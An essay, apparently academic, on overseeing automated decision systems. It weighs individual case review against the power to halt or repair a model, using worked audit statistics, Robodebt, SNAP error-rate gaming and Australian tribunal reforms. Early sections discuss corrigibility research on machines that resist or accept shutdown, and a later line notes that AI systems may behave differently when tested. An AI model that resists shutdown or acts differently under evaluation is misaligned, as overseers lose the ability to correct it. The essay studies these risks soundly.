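Even if the veto is a halt, the game leaves out modification. An agency might stop its model, remove the rule about mismatched addresses and restart it a month later. The value of stopping would then depend on what the agency learned and how well it repaired the model, and could be well above 0. A bad repair could also leave the agency worse off than before. An error rate for allowing or forbidding actions doesn't account for either outcome.

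### Definitions that concern the system itself

The usual definitions of corrigibility are about changing or stopping the agent, so they are closer to system-level authority than the game is. Soares and colleagues ask a system to cooperate with any intervention that its creators consider corrective, according to *New paper* (2014), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of their work. Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) similarly requires that an agent not resist when authorised parties change its initial goals and constraints.

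Neither definition requires the intervention to be wise. A system that lets its creators replace a good goal with a bad one is still corrigible. Evidence of poor human judgement is therefore relevant to how useful corrigibility is, but it doesn't settle whether a given machine is corrigible.

The off-switch game does not separate these questions, because its machine accepts a veto only when the overseer's judgement is worth having. Other designs try to make the machine accept a veto without relying on the quality of that judgement. Utility indifference, for example, gives the machine a compensating reward when it receives a shutdown instruction, set so that it gains nothing by seeking or avoiding shutdown. Carey and Everitt point out that such a machine may still have no reason to keep its off switch working or to make sure people give it the right instruction. Hudson instead proposes a machine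 that pursues the reward it predicts it would get if it could prevent changes to its goal without losing any reward, so it gains nothing by actually preventing them.

If such a method works, even a bad overseer can stop the machine. The sceptic can reply that this is the problem. In the original example, a machine that reliably obeys an overseer who decides by coin toss produces 2, when it could have produced 4 by ignoring the overseer.

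Carey and Everitt deal with this by making the overseer part of the definition. They call a system "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** if the human requests shutdown, the system shuts down with probability 1, along with any other agents it has created.
- **Vigilance:** the system ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information the human has, letting it continue would be worse on average than stopping it.
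- **Caution:** shutting the system down does no harm on average, so its expected value is at least 0.

They prove that a system meeting all three conditions will, on average, benefit the human or at least do no harm. Whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient system complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The overall result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, and caution guarantees that always stopping is worth 0 or more.

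This standard is easier on the overseer than the game in one respect, because a vigilant human may request shutdown too often. Even a human who always requested it would count as vigilant, though the system would then be useless. Better information lets the human stay vigilant with fewer unnecessary stops. In another respect the standard is very strict, because vigilance must hold with probability 1. Carey and Everitt warn that after a single lapse, the human is no longer guaranteed to be in control.

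Their definition covers only shutdown, which they treat as the key case partly because a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections. But an engineer who faces no resistance can still retrain a model badly, and none of the three conditions concerns the engineer's skill.

### Causes that survive the reply

Some causes of failed review don't apply as well to correction. Reviewers tire after fifty requests, or get only eighteen minutes per claim, because they have so many cases to review, and decisions about whether to halt a model come up far less often.

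The loss from stopping does carry over, and it often grows. If switching off the system in the first example loses 6 because claims pile up, a perfect overseer achieves 6.8 instead of 8. Wrongly stopping a good system loses 16 instead of 10, so an overseer who errs with probability e achieves 6.8 − 15.6e. That falls below 4 once e exceeds about 18%, compared with a third when stopping caused no loss. If stopping lost more than 20, even a perfect overseer would leave a harmful system running. Carey and Everitt included the condition of caution to rule out this kind of indispensability, but an agency may have created it by dismissing the staff who used to decide claims, even if the system did nothing to bring it about.

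Competition can make halting a system even harder. Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries whose AI systems respond to cyberattacks. If both systems wait for human approval, each country scores 6. If both act at once, each scores 3. If only one acts, its country scores 4 and the other scores 2. Either system would wait if the other were switched off, but a system does better by acting at once if the other is likely to do so. Companies could face a similar choice about whether to halt a product while a rival keeps selling, although Agrawal and colleagues model the machines' choices, not those of the people in charge.

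An overseer who can halt or retrain the system also depends on the operator for information, as a reviewer does, wherever the operator supplies the aggregate evidence. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.4, so leaving the system running is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and suppose the operator reports every month that all is well, whatever has happened. The report carries no information, so a vigilant overseer would ignore it and stop the system. An overseer who takes the report at face value makes much the same mistake as a reviewer who accepts the model's stated reason for refusing a claim, except that the overseer's mistake affects every claimant.

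The evidence for deference is weaker, because Green's examples don't show how often review reassures officials. Managers may also have reasons to distrust a model, such as a rising number of appeals, that their reviewers don't have.

Halting a model takes less expertise than repairing it. The head of the benefits agency can see that the model refuses 35% of recent movers and 10% of other people, and can stop it without knowing how it works. But it takes technical skill to find the address rule, remove it and check that the new version hasn't learned a substitute for it. If the agency depends on the model's supplier for that skill, it also has to rely on the supplier to say whether the repair worked.

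## The case that halting a system is a different task

People who are poor at judging single outputs might still do well at deciding whether to halt a whole system, because an institution making that decision can pool thousands of cases, wait for more evidence, hire experts, run tests, and then act once for everybody. Douek likewise calls for "more proactive and continuous" governance of social media. Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, replied that calling some things "systemic" and others not doesn't amount to systems thinking. The reply applies here too, since an institution's advantages matter only if they help it find faults that reviewers miss.

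### Green's institutional oversight

Green wants governments to stop relying on case review and adopt "institutional oversight", which has two stages. In the first, an agency that wants to use an algorithm writes a report justifying its use. The agency starts by checking for "red lines", uses that are unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is. Many scholars and campaigners put police facial recognition in this class. The agency then considers how much individual discretion the decision calls for and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Trustworthiness depends on rigorous tests for that particular task and on openness about the code and training data.

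If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the deciding. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In mixed cases, people should also decide without it unless research on that use shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

An agency that plans to have staff work with the algorithm also needs evidence that they can oversee it. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public, followed by experiments with the practitioners. Since most studies find that reviewers do badly, Green wants agencies to assume that their own reviewers will too until they have evidence otherwise.

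In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency may not use the algorithm until it is approved. For local governments, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the procedure they already follow for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, take comments and explain how the final rule responds to them.

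Both stages come before adoption. Green asks agencies to plan how they will monitor staff afterwards, for instance by checking whether overrides differ by race, but sets out no procedure for withdrawing approval. Earlier in the paper, Green writes that if an algorithm cannot be improved enough, "the appropriate remedy is to stop using the algorithm", without saying who should decide this or on what evidence.

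Cambridge has since run into this gap. The ordinance provides for monitoring by requiring the city manager to send the council an annual surveillance report (City of Cambridge, 2019). But when the police asked for drones and other equipment in early 2025, a dispute broke out over whether the council could shut down a programme it had already approved. According to BINJ's *In Trump Era, Even Progressive Cambridge Picks Surveillance Over Civil Liberties* (2025), the city's lawyers said it could not. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union, which helped write the ordinance, said that a power to withdraw approval had been "the explicit intention".

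Councils do sometimes withdraw a tool. *Cambridge council drops gun violence surveillance tool to protect minorities, immigrants*, an article on the conservative news site The Post Millennial, reports that the council voted to end a gunshot detection system after more than a decade of use. In Boston, which has a similar ordinance, the council can decide after a yearly review whether departments should change how they use surveillance technology, according to the city's *Boston's Use of Surveillance Technology*. Still, Green's proposal is mostly about whether to adopt a system. Detecting that a system already in use has gone wrong is a separate problem, and partly a statistical one.

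### What weak reviewers can do as auditors

Suppose the imaginary benefits agency takes two of its twenty reviewers off their usual work and has them audit a random 1,000 of the month's 10,000 decisions. They are not good at it. They flag only 40% of the wrong decisions, and they also flag 5% of the right ones. The model normally gets 5% of decisions wrong, so the share they flag is

0.40 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 6.75%.

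Then a fault raises the model's error rate to 15%. The auditors, who are no better than before, now flag

0.40 × 15% + 0.05 × 85% = 10.25%.

To tell whether the rise could be luck, the agency needs the standard error, which measures how much a sample's result typically varies by chance. For 1,000 cases at the normal rate, it is √(0.0675 × 0.9325 / 1,000), or about 0.8 percentage points. The flagged share has risen by 3.5 points, about 4.4 standard errors, which would almost never happen by chance. With an audit of only 100 cases, the standard error would be about 2.5 points, so the same rise would be only 1.4 standard errors and could easily be luck.

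| Per 1,000 decisions | Model working normally | Model with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 50 | 150 |
| Wrong decisions flagged | 20 | 60 |
| Right decisions flagged | 47.5 | 42.5 |
| Total flagged | 67.5 | 102.5 |
| Wrong decisions missed | 30 | 90 |
| Wrong decisions left if staff reverse everything flagged | 77.5 | 132.5 |

As case reviewers, the same two people would let 60% of wrong decisions through. When the model is working normally, 70% of the decisions they flag are right, so reversing every flagged decision would raise the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 77.5. Their flags are too unreliable for correcting individual decisions, but they still show clearly when the system has broken.

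The agency could turn this into a rule, such as halting the model whenever the flagged share is more than two standard errors above normal. With 1,000 audited cases, that threshold is about 8.3%, and the rule would halt a healthy model in roughly 2% of months and leave a faulty one running in roughly 2%. These are the error rates that matter in the off-switch game when the action under review is keeping a system running, and they are far below the 60% of wrong decisions that the same people miss in single cases. With 100 audited cases, the rule would catch the fault only about a third of the time.

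The numbers are invented, so the example shows only that an agency can review individual cases poorly and still make good decisions about halting. How well auditors can detect a rise in errors depends on the gap between the rates at which they flag wrong and right decisions. Here, each extra percentage point of error raises the flagged share by 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35 points. If the auditors caught only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, and still flagged 5% of right decisions, each extra point would add 0.086 points. They would then have to audit about 13,500 cases to get an equally clear signal, which is more than the agency decides in a month.

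The agency can also work backwards from the flagged share to the error rate. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain the formula that epidemiologists use when a medical test makes mistakes. In the terms of the audit, it is

error rate = (flagged share − share of right decisions flagged) / (share of wrong decisions flagged − share of right decisions flagged).

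Here that gives (10.25 − 5) / (40 − 5) = 15%. If the agency knows both of the auditors' flagging rates, the standard error is about 2.7 points, so the agency can be fairly sure the true figure is well above 5%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the same correction when AI models grade the work of other AI systems.

Somebody still has to pool the right cases. The original fault in the benefits model affected 100 recent movers in a month, or 1% of all decisions. Auditors would flag 5% of decisions even if every decision were right. If the model made no other mistakes, they would flag 5.35% in a random audit of 1,000 decisions, which is about half a standard error above that baseline. If they audited all 400 movers instead, they would flag 13.75%, which is eight standard errors above it. The auditors would therefore find the fault easily with fewer files,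 provided that somebody had thought to compare people who had moved with people who hadn't.

### Random mistakes and shared blind spots

So far the auditors have missed errors roughly at random. A tired or hurried auditor misses one mover's wrong refusal and catches the next, which weakens the signal but doesn't remove it. The result is different when the auditors agree with the faulty rule.

Suppose the rise in the error rate from 5% to 15% comes entirely from the rule about mismatched addresses, and the auditors also think that a mismatch is a good reason to refuse a claim. They still flag 40% of ordinary errors, but they flag only 5% of the rule's errors, the same rate at which they flag correct decisions. In 1,000 cases, they flag 20 of the 50 ordinary errors, 5 of the 100 errors that the rule causes, and 42.5 of the 850 correct decisions. The total is 67.5, the same as when the model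 was working normally.

No sample size can reveal this fault, because auditing all 10,000 decisions would only give the agency a more precise 6.75%. For the errors that the rule causes, the denominator in the formula is 5 − 5 = 0. As Edwards and colleagues point out, a test that is equally likely to be positive for true cases and for everyone else gives no information about how common true cases are. An agency runs this risk when the people who wrote the rule trained its auditors, or when the auditors had applied the rule themselves. Some Robodebt officers, for example, had applied income averaging, the scheme's method of spreading a yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights.

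Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, separates the two kinds of error in a mathematical model of panels. Each member's score combines the true quality of a case, a lasting bias and random noise. Averaging the scores of k members shrinks the noise, but if the correlation between their biases is ρ, the panel removes bias only as well as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent members would. Twelve people with ρ = 0.9 do the work of about 1.1. Meanwhile, the noise in their average falls to 29% of one member's. The panel's verdicts become much more consistent while staying nearly as biased as one person's, so an agency that took consistency as a sign of accuracy would be misled.

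An agency that wants larger audits may use AI models as auditors, but these models make many of the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 51 test items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten AI judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and reports that choosing models from different families or wording the prompts differently did not get rid of the shared errors. These panels still beat a single judge, but an agency that counted the votes as independent would be far too confident in a unanimous verdict.

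Shared bias spoiled a large audit of American food aid. State staff decide who qualifies for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) and how much each household gets. According to the US Department of Agriculture fact sheet *SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2018), states then check about 50,000 randomly chosen cases a year, and federal staff recheck about 25,000 of those. States could win bonuses for low error rates and risked penalties for high ones.

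In 2015 the USDA Office of Inspector General reported that states had hired consultants who taught their auditors to explain errors away. An auditor who found an overpayment might ask for extra payslips, hoping to lower the person's average income, or look for unreported expenses. Auditors did not make the same effort with cases that looked correct. In seven of the eight states the inspectors visited, the reported error rate fell by an average of 55% between the year before the state hired a consultant and the year after. The department's nutrition service objected that the audit had not documented other possible causes. The inspectors accepted that other factors might have contributed, but found no evidence that better training or technology explained such sudden drops.

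Similar coaching could hide a serious fault at the benefits agency. If it halved both of the auditors' flagging rates, to 20% and 2.5%, while the true error rate tripled, the flagged share would fall from 6.75% to about 5.1%, and managers would probably take the drop as good news.

Checking more SNAP cases in the same way would not have exposed the bias. The inspectors found it by rereading 140 cases, going through the consultants' contracts and reports, and interviewing staff, including some who had objected to the new methods. USDA itself reviewed every state, found problems that needed correcting in 42 of them, and suspended its error rates for 2015 and 2016. The national rate for 2017 was 6.3%. Agri-Pulse's *States fiddle with SNAP error rates to win bonuses from USDA* gives a rate of 3.66% for 2014. USDA attributes the 2017 figure to better measurement, though payments may have become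 less accurate in the meantime.

Institutions found and corrected a bias that no single auditor's file would have revealed, which supports the view that they can do more than reviewers. But they were slow. One of the eight states had hired its consultant in 2004, and an expert panel had warned in 1987 that letting states audit themselves created a conflict of interest. The temptation to hide errors has probably grown since. USDA (2026) puts the national error rate for 2025 at 10.62% and says that states at 6% or above will have to pay 5% to 15% of the cost of benefits, in most cases from as early as October 2027.

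An organisation can also miss problems because of the way it passes on information. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automated check flagged none of 100 test conversations, in which human reviewers found 23 separate defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the AI model that scored them noted a suspected bug in 125. But the check failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule, so the notes had no effect. People who looked only at the failure rate would have seen zero, even though the evidence was already in the company's records.

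### Baselines, rare errors and tests

The agency's calculation relied on knowing that the auditors normally flag 6.75% of decisions. If the model had had the fault from its first day, they would have flagged 10.25% every month and nobody would have seen a rise. Even an agency whose model started without the fault might have only one earlier audit of 1,000 cases to compare with. Chance affects both audits, so the same rise would be 2.8 standard errors instead of 4.4.

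The agency also has to know how accurate its auditors are. A flagged share of 10.25% could mean that the model's error rate has tripled, or that it is still 5% and the auditors, perhaps after a training course, now flag 8.7% of correct decisions. Edwards and colleagues note that researchers rarely know such rates with certainty. In their example, 5.3% of a group of pregnant people in East Africa tested positive for HIV. Correcting for the test's mistakes lowers the estimate to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, largely because the study that measured the test's accuracy included only 32 people without HIV. The agency could measure its auditors' accuracy by planting errors in their files, as the EDPS recommends, but it would learn only about the kinds of error it thought to plant.

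Rare errors are harder still. If an audit of n cases finds no example of a particular type of error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level. This shortcut is called the rule of three, and Zhang and colleagues also use it. A clean audit of 1,000 cases is therefore compatible with an error rate of 0.3%, or 30 people a month at the agency. If the auditors recognise only 40% of such errors, the same result is compatible with errors affecting 75 people a month.

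For a catastrophic error, even a much lower rate would matter. A mistake that leaves a family homeless might happen once in every 100,000 decisions, or about once every ten months. The audit covers a tenth of decisions and the auditors catch 40% of the errors in the files they review, so they would find one of these cases about every 21 years. The agency will almost certainly hear about such a case first from the family, a lawyer or a journalist. If the harm is grave enough, a single confirmed case may justify a halt, and waiting for a statistical signal would be a mistake. But to confirm that case, somebody has to judge one file correctly, and the pooled evidence was supposed to make that task less important.

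All of these estimates also assume that a system behaves the same in use as in testing, but an AI system that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently.

### Halting as the default

An institution may not need to settle any of this before it acts, because it can adopt a rule of halting a system whenever there is serious doubt. Under that rule, an agency that doesn't know its auditors' accuracy or the model's normal error rate has a reason to stop the model, and the people who want to keep it have to produce the missing evidence. Green's grid contains a similar rule for adoption, since people go on deciding alone in doubtful cases, but Green does not explicitly extend it to systems already in use.

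Halting also takes much less understanding than repair. In the radiology example from Gaube and colleagues, the clinical lead who suspends the tool needs only evidence that it is performing badly, and the vendor can look for the reason. To repair the tool well, people have to trace how the data sources, suppliers and parts of the model fit together, and retraining may still not remove the fault. An institution that halts by default can act on what it knows while someone else finds out the rest.

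A rule about doubtful systems does not help with a problem that everyone has missed, because it applies only once somebody has a doubt. When SNAP error rates were falling, most officials had a figure that indicated improvement.

The default is also much less attractive when stopping does harm. Gaube and colleagues include the disruption from a mistaken intervention among the factors that determine whether intervening is feasible. At the benefits agency, a month's halt would leave 6,000 of the 10,000 claimants waiting. Suppose the model's error rate really has risen to 15%, and that the staff, or a repaired model, would get 5% of the claims wrong. The halt would prevent 1,000 wrong decisions, so it would do more good than harm if a wrong decision is more than six times as bad as a month's wait. That seems likely for somebody whose only income is the benefit, though for that person the wait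 may be nearly as bad as a refusal.

If the halt lasts a second month, the queue grows to 12,000, and the extra month prevents another 1,000 wrong decisions. The second month is justified only if a wrong decision is more than twelve times as bad as a month's wait, and the third only if it is more than eighteen times as bad. If the alarm was false and the error rate was 5% all along, the halt prevents nothing and everybody in the queue has waited for no reason. So the case for halting before investigating is strong for a short pause and weakens with every month the investigation takes.

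The agency could prepare for a halt in advance by keeping fifty trained staff instead of twenty. They could decide all 10,000 claims by hand, so nobody would wait longer while the agency investigated, and it could halt the model on little more than a suspicion. But in most months it would be paying thirty people whose work the model was supposed to do.

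## The case that each level depends on the other

An agency that is ready to halt its model on suspicion still needs a reason to suspect a problem. An audit may provide one, but so may a single claimant who successfully appeals a wrong refusal, if an official notices the ruling. On this view, case review and system-level authority are parts of one arrangement, in which case review supplies the warnings and whoever can change the system corrects the same error for people who never complained.

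### From 10,000 errors to 14 warnings

Suppose a faulty system makes 10,000 wrong decisions. People challenge 2% of them, and reviewers overturn 70% of the ones they see. In 10% of those cases, somebody also reports that the fault may be systemic, meaning that it probably affects many other people. The number of warnings is

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.70 × 0.10 = 14.

| Step | Share | Number left | What could reduce the share to zero |
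|---|---|---|---|
| The system makes wrong decisions | | 10,000 | |
| People challenge them | 2% | 200 | Nobody knows that they can appeal |
| Reviewers overturn them | 70% | 140 | Reviewers agree with the faulty rule, or cannot change the result |
| Somebody reports a systemic fault | 10% | 14 | The agency pays the claimant and nobody asks why it had to |

Case review alone corrects 140 of the 10,000 decisions. If one warning leads the agency to fix the system and reopen its old files, the other 9,860 people can get their money too.

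Because the shares multiply, no warning arrives if any share is zero, however well the other steps work. Reviewers don't have to be very accurate, though. If they caught only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, about three warnings would still get through. Perfect reviewers would raise the number from 14 to only 20, whereas reporting every overturned decision would raise it to 140. Poor review therefore reduces the number of warnings but doesn't stop them all, unless the reviewers share a blind spot about this fault and overturn nothing.

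In the imaginary benefits agency, which makes 100 wrong refusals a month, the same shares produce a warning about once every seven months. By then the agency has wrongly refused 700 recent movers, and a single warning could easily look like a stray mistake. But the warning would include a detail the auditors lacked, that the claimant had just moved house, so they would know to compare movers with everyone else.

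People who complain are a poor sample of the people a fault affects. An error that takes a few dollars from each of many claimants may prompt hardly any appeals, and some people with large losses cannot get legal help. *Automated decision-making*, a chapter of an Australian Senate committee's 2024 report on AI, quotes evidence in which the Law Council of Australia recommended random human audits, with particular attention to groups who may struggle to get legal help.

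### A hearing owed to the claimant

Another argument for case review doesn't depend on how many errors it catches. When a public body refuses somebody an income, it owes that person reasons and a chance to answer them. The Australian Council of Social Service told the same Senate committee that people affected by automated decisions should get an understandable explanation, a fair opportunity to challenge the result, and information about who can help them do so. Even where the EU's privacy law permits a fully automated decision, the person affected can usually obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the outcome, as Levitina (2024) explains in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*.

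Suppose the benefits agency could prove that its model decides disputed claims more accurately than its appeals officers do. If it abolished appeals for that reason, a claimant could still object that nobody with the power to change the decision had listened to their account. Courts hear defendants even though juries make mistakes, and few people would want to stop hearings because a statistical model predicted guilt more accurately. Evidence that reviewers miss errors is a reason to train them better or give them more time, and it may be a reason not to rely on them as the main safeguard. But the agency would still owe the claimant a hearing.

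However, some reviews are too poor to satisfy the right. European guidance requires a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to look at more than the machine's output. A reviewer who approves a refusal without opening the claimant's documents has not given that person a hearing. Evidence of automation bias can therefore show that an agency is failing in its duty, even when its decisions happen to be correct. Levitina adds that the people affected cannot influence the quality of their reviewer.

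The argument also doesn't excuse leaving a faulty system in place. Even if an agency gave every recent mover a patient hearing, it would still be obliged to stop the model from refusing next month's movers because they had moved.

### Carney's stress test

Australia has rebuilt much of its system for both kinds of oversight since Robodebt. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong investigative powers, reported on the scheme in 2023. A new Administrative Review Tribunal, which can look at a government decision afresh and replace it, began work in October 2024. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, asks how the reforms would perform if there were another bad scheme.

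Carney imagines a programme with all of Robodebt's features except its illegality. The courts ended Robodebt on a point of law after more than three years, but they might have no grounds to stop a lawful scheme that miscalculated debts. In a second version, the programme uses a sophisticated machine learning or language model. Carney doubts that either scheme would have ended under the old rules without a change of government, and then asks four questions about the new rules.

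From 10 December 2026, an amendment to Australia's privacy law will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies that they use automation for decisions with significant effects, but not how the automation works. Freedom of information law would still exempt any crucial details contained in cabinet papers, because the government rejected the Royal Commission's proposal to end that exemption.

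Only about one in 2,000 Robodebt debts reached a tribunal. Claimants must complete an internal review before going to a tribunal, and the department allows itself 49 days for that review. The law also generally lets them challenge only a final decision. They cannot, for example, challenge the result of an algorithm that assigns unemployed people to a level of job-seeking support, although they can lose payments for failing to meet the obligations attached to that level. Carney would allow appeals against that algorithm but not against tools that choose whom to investigate for fraud, because selection by a program does no more harm than selection by a human investigator. A regulator should still check those tools for bias, but it would have to do so without any appeals to draw on.

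A successful review could lead to action on the whole system, because the tribunal's president can now notify ministers, agencies and the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body, of systemic issues. The minister or agency concerned then has three months to tell the Council what it has done or plans to do. Carney calls this a considerable advance but finds no guarantee that agencies will meet the deadline or fix the problem.

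The government has a mixed record of repairing faults that everyone could see. Officials suspended debt recovery fairly promptly after a 2024 tribunal ruling about how to assign people's earnings to fortnights. The employment department was much slower over automatic penalties for jobseekers. Parliament had made cancelling payments discretionary in 2022, but the computer kept cancelling them automatically, and the department waited ten months after recognising the problem before pausing the penalties. No tribunal case had revealed that fault. In Britain, the government refused to rebuild its main working-age benefit, Universal Credit, after similar findings about the timing of earnings, because it judged the cost too high.

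Carney concludes that Australia has restored adequate ways to correct individual errors but has neglected systemic harm and its causes. The first part of that conclusion is generous, because few people reach the tribunal. It is more accurate for those who do, since their cases now have a better chance of counting for other people too.

Carney thinks the most promising remedy is a proposal by the legal scholars Sheehy and Ng for a single body with both functions, which Australia does not have. The body would review individual cases on request, or automatically in high-profile matters, and continually monitor whether the system was working as intended. The same staff could then see both the overturned decisions and the error rates, so one institution would not have to warn another.

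### Two notices

The tribunal's use of its new power gives some idea of how well the last step in the chain works. Kyrou (2026), the tribunal's president, explains in *Identifying and notifying systemic issues* that the tribunal finalises more than 65,000 cases a year, so no president could spot every pattern personally. All members and staff are expected to look for them. By the end of July 2026, when the tribunal had finalised roughly 100,000 cases, Kyrou had issued two notices. That is not many, though the ratio is less alarming than it looks because one notice can be based on many cases.

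Kyrou gave the first notice after the 2024 ruling on earnings. The social services department disagreed with the tribunal's interpretation of the law and kept using its own while it appealed, and Kyrou asked whether agencies may do that. The Administrative Review Council decided not to hold an inquiry, but its June 2026 *Statement of Position* says that agencies cannot ignore a ruling they dislike. They can appeal, ask for a stay, or pause the other cases the ruling affects, and otherwise they must apply it.

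The High Court eventually upheld the department's interpretation, which shows that warnings from case review can be wrong. An agency that rewrote its software after every ruling against it might have to change it back. Pausing the affected cases is a partial halt, which is easier to undo.

The dispute also shows why correction cannot depend on complaints. Carney puts the number of overpayments and underpayments at 100,000 or more, built up from fortnightly errors that often looked small. Austaxpolicy's *Ombudsman releases second investigation report* describes a report on the same problem, in which the Commonwealth Ombudsman told the agencies to work out how past miscalculations had affected people and to plan a fair remedy. The agencies accepted all eight recommendations.

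The second notice concerns tax refunds. When the government believes it has overpaid a family's benefits, the tax office automatically takes the family's refund to reduce the debt. Kyrou (2025), in *Notice of Systemic Issue No 1 of 2025*, reports about 156,000 of these transactions in 2024–25. The process does not consider hardship or whether the family has already agreed to a repayment plan. The tax office did not mention any way to object in its letters. When people went to the tribunal, the social services department argued that the tax office had made the decision, and the tax office argued that the law didn't make it reviewable. In some cases the tax office returned the refund and the applicant withdrew the case.

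Every step in the chain was failing here, and the warning got through only because a member of the tribunal's registry staff noticed that the cases looked alike. According to Accountants Daily's *Taxpayer’s fight with the ATO highlights systemic issues with automated offsets*, the tribunal dismissed one taxpayer's application for lack of jurisdiction but noted that the case had highlighted a systemic issue. The simple calculation is therefore too strict in one respect, because a failed challenge can also produce a warning if somebody sees enough files to recognise the pattern.

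Acting on the warning took much longer. The Australian Taxation Office replied in *ATO acknowledges Tribunal notice of systemic issue* (2025) that it had been working on the problem with other agencies since May 2024. The Administrative Review Council opened an inquiry and planned to report between July and September 2026, according to its *Recovery by the Commissioner of Taxation of Family Assistance Debts Inquiry*. Its *Meeting of ARC 29 July 2026* (2026) records that members were still working on recommendations, and that a new bill would address parts of the problem. The president can give notice of a problem and the Council can inquire into it, but neither can order a halt. If the tax office carried on at the 2024–25 rate, it took money from refunds about 135,000 more times between the notice and the July 2026 meeting.

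### The aged care assessment tool

Since November 2025, an algorithm has decided how much government-funded home support older Australians get. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers, and the Integrated Assessment Tool applies fixed rules to assign a funding level. HelloCare (2026), a trade publication, reports that the tool's designers had expected assessors to be able to adjust its results, but the government removed that ability at launch.

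The independent MP Kate Chaney writes in The New Daily's *We said ‘never again’ after Robodebt* that a reviewer in the department or at the tribunal can only order another assessment, after which the tool decides again. Because the tool follows fixed rules, the same answers should produce the same result. A second assessment can help if the first assessor recorded something wrongly, but a fault in the rules would survive any number of appeals, and reviewers would overturn none of the decisions it caused.

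Warnings came instead from complaints. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reports that the tool attracted hundreds of them, and that the Ombudsman at first investigated the complaints and not the tool itself. By October the inquiry had widened. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman found the system's administration unreasonable and recommended letting officials replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's results were right or estimate how many were wrong. The complaints had shown that something might be wrong, but almost a year after launch there was still no public measure of how often the tool made mistakes.

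The department defends standard rules as a consistent and fair way to share limited funds. This is a serious point because overrides can bring back the inconsistency that the rules removed, as happened when American judges overrode risk scores. The department also cites 22,000 trials of the assessment questions, though the Ombudsman replied that these involved earlier versions of the tool.

A Senate committee has since called for assessors to have an override (Yesil, 2026, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*). The government plans a narrower review route for exceptional circumstances from January 2027 and has announced an independent review of the tool's rules, due to report in the first half of that year. An override would help some people sooner. If assessors had to record their reasons for using it, the independent reviewers could also see where clinicians and the algorithm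 most often disagree.

### When the agency gains from the errors

The chain depends on an agency wanting to hear about its mistakes. Suppose, though, that each of the 10,000 wrong decisions saves it A$2,000, or A$20 million in all. Repaying the 140 people who win their cases costs A$280,000, which is 1.4% of the saving. Repairing the system and repaying everybody costs the full A$20 million. An agency that must meet a savings target therefore has a reason to settle with the people who appeal and not look for the others. Under Robodebt, the government lost about 210 cases at the tribunal's first level and appealed none of them, which kept the rulings out of public view.

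Two scholars whom Carney discusses doubt that legal reform can overcome such incentives. Priergaard traces Robodebt to three features of Australian government: a budget process that requires savings, a split between the department that sets welfare policy and the one that delivers payments, and the system for enforcing benefit rules. The delivery department could not change policy, so it could find savings only in "service efficiencies and compliance". The Royal Commission's recommendations leave those pressures in place. Zalnieriute objects more generally that scholars and regulators have embraced transparency, individual rights and fair procedure without asking whether these can restrain power. Carney notes that Zalnieriute writes mainly about the power of technology companies, so applying the objection to a welfare agency requires further argument.

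If this argument is right, neither kind of oversight works while the agency gains from the errors. The agency can absorb the cost of case review, and the officials who could halt the system are counting on the savings it produces.

Defenders of legal reform can reply that some of the institutions in the chain don't answer to the agency. A court ended Robodebt without changing any savings target, although it took years. The tribunal's president can now send an important case to a panel of senior members, whose rulings other members must consider. The tribunal can also publish its reasons, so an agency can no longer count on keeping a defeat quiet by not appealing. Kyrou issued the notice on tax refunds even though both agencies denied there was any decision to review. Compensation claims can also turn a saving into a loss, though the agency may not have to pay until long after the officials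 responsible have moved on.

These replies show that an agency's incentives don't always determine the outcome. They are less convincing about speed. One of the old tactics may also still work, since an agency can end a case by paying the claimant before the tribunal rules. Carney believes the reforms have stopped this kind of gaming, but that publicity now depends on the tribunal choosing to use its powers, because its second-level hearings in social security cases are no longer public.

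Carney accepts much of the structural critique and looks for a change that a government might make. Governments don't publicise large savings measures before the budget, so consulting claimants before the announcement is unrealistic. Carney suggests starting such a scheme as a trial that officials can change in response to what claimants report. The finance department would have to accept from the outset that the savings might be much smaller than forecast, and Carney expects getting that acceptance to be as hard as it was under Robodebt.

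## Robodebt

Starting in 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme used an unlawful and often inaccurate method to calculate many supposed overpayments of social security benefits. Government lawyers had raised the legal problem in 2014, and from 2016 a tribunal set aside individual debts based on the method, but the government kept using it until November 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations to prevent a repeat.

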